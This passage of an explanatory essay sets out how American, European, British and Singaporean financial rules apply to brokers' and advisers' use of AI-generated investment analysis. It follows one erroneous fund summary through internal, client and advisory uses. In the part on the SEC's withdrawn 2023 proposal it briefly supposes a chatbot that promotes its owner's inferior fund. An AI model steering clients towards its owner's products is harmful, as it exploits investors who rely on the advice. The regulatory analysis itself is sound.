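SEC and FINRA rules also require brokers to keep their business communications, either in a form that nobody can alter or with a record of every change. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for failing to preserve business messages that staff had sent by text and private messaging apps. An analyst who consults a chatbot on a private phone creates a similar gap in the firm's records. It is less clear whether a firm has to keep every question an employee types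 into an approved assistant. Plyler (2025), in a law firm blog post titled *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, treats chatbot outputs as communications that firms may have to review and retain, depending on the audience.

A stricter SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, applies when a broker recommends an investment to a private individual. The broker must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. It must also understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation suits that particular customer.

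### One fund summary, three uses

Suppose a broker's AI assistant summarises a fund that returned 4% over three years while its index returned 7%. The assistant makes the mistake described above and writes that the fund lost 2% and trailed the index by nine points.

An analyst first puts the summary in a note to colleagues. Rule 2210 doesn't apply, because nobody outside the firm sees the note. The broker still has to supervise the analyst's work and keep the note, since it concerns the firm's business. If a colleague spots the error, the firm can correct it with no harm to any client.

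Next, a colleague emails the summary to a client. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence. The rule's ban on misleading statements now covers the false nine-point gap. If the email counts as sales material for a mutual fund, it must also give the fund's fees and its average annual total returns over one, five and ten years. A model that answers only the question about three years would leave these out.

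The number of recipients affects who has to read the email before it goes out. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains that a registered principal, a qualified supervisor, must approve a retail communication before use, while firms can review correspondence in other ways. If the employee sends the summary to ten clients on Monday and another 16 two weeks later, its 26 recipients make it a retail communication. Software can help the principal check it, but a model can't register as a principal, so it can't give the approval.

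The broker's own chatbot might also send the summary straight to customers. According to freewritings.law's *Frequently Asked Questions for FINRA Member Firms on AI Use* (2024), FINRA says that chatbot messages may fall under the same categories as other communications. But the categories depend on how many people receive a message, and a chatbot can give each of 1,000 customers a slightly different version. Each version looks like correspondence, though together they reach as many people as an advertisement. No principal could approve them all in advance, so in practice the firm has to test the chatbot beforehand and sample its answers afterwards.

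Finally, the broker uses the summary to tell a client to sell the fund and buy an index tracker. Regulation Best Interest applies even if the broker says this by phone. The broker has to consider the client's wider finances, which the summary doesn't cover. The nine-point error doesn't automatically put the broker in breach, because the duty is to use reasonable care, not to be right every time. But the fund's factsheet would have shown the correct return, and a broker who didn't take a minute to check it would have a weak defence.

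| Duty | Internal note | Email to one client | Recommendation to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise the employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if written, plus the customer's profile |
| Fair and balanced content | No | Yes | Yes, if written |
| Principal's approval in advance | No | No, unless it reaches more than 25 retail investors | The same as for the email |
| Regulation Best Interest | No | Only if it amounts to a recommendation | Yes |

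The text and its error are the same in each case. An assistant can't determine which duties apply without information about where its answer will go, and the employee who forwards the answer may not consider those duties.

### What an analyst's signature means

The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003) also requires the analyst mainly responsible for a published research report to certify that it accurately reflects their personal views. The SEC introduced the rule after some analysts published opinions they didn't hold. It generally doesn't cover internal notes or analyses for fewer than 15 people. FINRA's limit is 25, so an analysis for 20 clients could be correspondence under FINRA's rule and a research report under the SEC's.

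The certificate covers the analyst's views, not the accuracy of each fact. An analyst can honestly sign a report drafted by a model after reading it and agreeing with it, even if a sales figure in it is wrong, but can't honestly sign a recommendation without having formed an opinion of the company. The SEC also warned that a rating that contradicts the analysis could make the certificate false. Generated reports sometimes contradict themselves, so they carry some risk of this.

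When a firm publishes research that comes from a quantitative model and has no named analyst, the firm itself may certify that the report accurately reflects its model. It isn't clear whether a language model would qualify, and the certificate would mean very little if it did. A quantitative model applies a fixed method, so someone can check whether the report matches it. But a language model can produce different conclusions from the same filing on different runs, and a report of any of them would accurately reflect the model.

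The SEC has rarely enforced Regulation AC. *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation* (Lofchie) describes one case, in which an analyst kept a "buy" rating on a company while saying in private messages that it deserved a downgrade. The SEC suspended him for a year and fined him $100,000. Compliance Week's writer had never covered the rule in the 13 years since its adoption. The private messages exposed the analyst's real opinion, but there may be no such messages if an analyst has no opinion and simply signs what a model wrote. A log showing that the report was open for only 40 seconds could still be evidence that the analyst barely read it.

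FINRA hasn't settled how its 2008 guidance on ghostwritten material applies to AI-generated text. One of its officials hesitated to say, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers*.

### Investment advisers and the SEC

Investment advisers, who charge for advice instead of earning commissions on trades, answer to the SEC or to their state. They owe each client a fiduciary duty to serve the client's interests with care and loyalty. Unlike Regulation Best Interest, this duty covers the whole relationship and protects institutions as well as private individuals. In its 2019 interpretation of the duty, the SEC says advisers must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Generated analysis can have both flaws, so an adviser who knows how often generated memos contain errors but checks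 none of the memos would struggle to argue that the investigation was reasonable.

In July 2023 the SEC tried to go further by proposing a rule requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. An app that nudged customers to trade because the broker earned more when they did would have been an obvious target. The definition of the technology was so broad that critics said it could include a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

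The proposal, which the House Democrats want the SEC to revive, could have helped with a chatbot that promotes its owner's inferior fund, but not with an ordinary error. The nine-point error benefits nobody, so there would have been no conflict of interest to eliminate.

The SEC's best-known AI cases so far concern false advertising. In March 2024, two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled the public about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that its models learned from clients' data when they didn't. The SEC relied on an existing rule that advisers must be able to back up their advertising. The same rule would apply to an adviser that advertised its assistant as "95% accurate". Neither case was about a wrong answer from a model, so they are little guide to how much checking the SEC expects.

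In October 2026 the SEC set out its examination priorities for the next 12 months, including new reviews of how brokers apply Regulation Best Interest, according to Almazora's *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026). The passages on AI use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to use it instead, as Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*. The term also covers ordinary chatbots, so its use doesn't mean the SEC is concerned with more powerful systems.

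### A gap in the guidance for banks

Under guidance from 2011, banks were expected to have people who hadn't built a model test it, challenge its assumptions and monitor its results. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI, because they are new and changing fast.

The guidance applies when a bank forecasts share returns with logistic regression, a method statisticians have understood for decades, but not when it asks a language model for the same forecast, even though the language model is harder to test. The bank must still manage its risks under its general duties, and it can apply the old methods voluntarily. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* also describes a risk management framework for AI in finance, published by a partnership between the Treasury and private companies. FINRA's rules still apply to a bank's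 brokerage arm.

### The European Union, Britain and Singapore

MiFID II, the European Union's main law for investment firms, requires information for clients to be fair, clear and not misleading, and personal advice to be suitable for the client. Under its detailed rules, a firm that gives advice through an automated system remains fully responsible for checking that the advice is suitable. The firm must also give retail clients a written explanation of why the advice suits them, normally before the trade. Regulation Best Interest does not require this explanation. If the firm's assistant gets a figure wrong, the explanation gives the client a chance to notice, though a model could write a persuasive explanation as easily as it wrote the advice.

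The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, applied these rules to AI in a May 2024 statement. It said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot such as ChatGPT, even without their managers' approval, so a firm can't ignore chatbot use on private phones.

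European market-abuse law is more specific about published investment recommendations. Authors have to separate facts from opinions, name their important sources and say so clearly when they doubt a source's reliability. Under these rules, a report like the one from Founder Securities, with its misdated cabinet meeting, would have had to name the source of its policy news. This requirement is similar to the source links Tian proposed for Chinese brokers.

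The EU's AI Act adds little. Its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which in finance includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not investment advice, research or trading. An assistant that helps a bank decide whether to lend to someone therefore faces far heavier rules under the act than one that advises the same person to put their savings into a single share. The act separately requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Clients probably know that already, and the experiments on AI influence suggest that knowing doesn't protect them much.

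Britain's FCA has chosen not to write special rules for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Once a firm has measured its assistant's error rate, the harm from those errors is plainly foreseeable. This could give firms a reason not to measure it, but the duty also requires them to monitor outcomes, so not knowing the error rate would be a poor defence.

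Britain also makes named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. The FCA can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, which should give someone at the firm a reason to ask how the assistant works. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how these duties apply to AI, including how much managers are expected to understand.

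Singapore has taken a more specific approach. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, its central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, explicitly including generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls on testing, human oversight, suppliers and model changes. The internal note about the fund and the recommendation to sell it would probably get different ratings, even though the same assistant wrote both.

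| | Main binding duty for personal advice | Text on AI | Force of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (brokers) | Regulation Best Interest | FINRA's annual reports | Advice that guides examinations |
| European Union | Suitability under MiFID II | ESMA's statement | Explains existing law |
| European Union | As above | AI Act | Binding, but investment analysis isn't on the high-risk list |
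| Britain | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty | No special rules | None |
| Singapore | Suitability rules | Draft guidelines of November 2025 | Not law, but guidelines affect how the regulator rates a firm |

### Are the existing rules enough?

Regulators who rely on existing rules call them technology-neutral, meaning that a firm has the same duty whatever tool it uses. There is a good case for this, since a client who sells a fund because of a false nine-point gap is equally badly off whether the mistake came from a model, a spreadsheet or a tired analyst. Stricter rules for AI could also push firms towards human work that contains more errors. Green and colleagues' study of brokers' valuation models shows that human analysis isn't a safe baseline.

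Rules about particular technologies also become outdated quickly. The SEC drafted its 2023 proposal mainly with predictive algorithms in mind, and within three years retail customers had agents that could place orders. To cover these agents, FINRA only had to say that its existing Rule 3110 applies to them.

The argument for AI-specific rules is that technology-neutral rules are less neutral than they look, because they were designed for material written by people. Human writers limit how much a firm can produce, and someone remembers where a figure came from. A principal can approve a few dozen retail communications a day, but not every answer from a chatbot. Analysts must also certify that a report reflects their own views, a requirement designed for analysts who had those views before the report existed.

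Neutral rules also leave each firm to decide how much checking is reasonable. They don't require anyone to measure or publish an assistant's error rate, so Bloomberg and Morgan Stanley can describe their testing without giving results. Because competitors don't publish error rates either, a firm that spends more on checking can't easily show clients that its analysis is better.

FINRA (2026) is already reviewing its rulebook and has held discussions with brokers on communications and research. The existing rules define who is responsible well, so that part needs little rewriting. Two narrow additions would probably help more than a general law on AI. One would require firms to keep the trace, as well as the prompt and the answer, for any generated analysis that reaches a client. The other would require them to check a random sample of those analyses against the sources and report the error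 rate to the regulator. Both would cost money, particularly for small brokers, and the error rates would mean little until firms counted errors in the same way. But with those figures, the regulator could use evidence to define "reasonable" checking, which it can't do now.

### When there is no regulated firm

All these duties apply only when a regulated firm is involved. If a broker's employee uses ChatGPT to prepare an analysis for a client, the broker is responsible for the result. But when a private investor asks ChatGPT whether to sell a fund, nobody has a duty under brokers' rules to supervise the answer, and an investor who follows it and loses money in practice bears the loss.

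The chatbot's owner may be subject to financial law. American law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and the owner of a chatbot with a monthly subscription could arguably fit that definition. Publishers are exempt. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters, largely because they gave every reader the same impersonal commentary. A chatbot with access to the user's age, savings and holdings isn't much like a newsletter. However, its owner sells a general-purpose tool and doesn't present itself as an adviser.

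In Britain, a business that isn't already authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may need authorisation to advise people on buying a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal. But the FCA has said that advice from general-purpose AI tools isn't covered by the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, which protect customers of authorised firms. An investor with a complaint about such a chatbot therefore has to rely on ordinary consumer law or sue for negligence. The chatbot's terms usually contain a warning not to rely on its answers, and the investor would have to show that the answer caused the loss.

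The EU's new product liability law won't fill this gap either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as those from a bad investment. From 9 December 2026 it treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective program without proving that anyone was careless.

The question of who must supervise is even harder when a customer connects a general chatbot to a broker. Robinhood has to supervise its own business, and an SEC rule on market access requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders. Those controls can stop an order for a million shares, but not a modest order based on a misread growth rate. Regulation Best Interest protects the customer only if the broker made a recommendation, and Robinhood maintains that hosting agents isn't advice. Until the SEC or a court decides whether it is, customers can't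 count on that protection.

The same advice can therefore come with different protection depending on who provides it. Mezzi, whose assistant ran on ChatGPT and Gemini, accepts a legal duty to its customers, so a customer who gets bad advice can complain to the firm, and a regulator can examine the firm's records. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question directly may get the same recommendation from the same model, but has neither of these protections.
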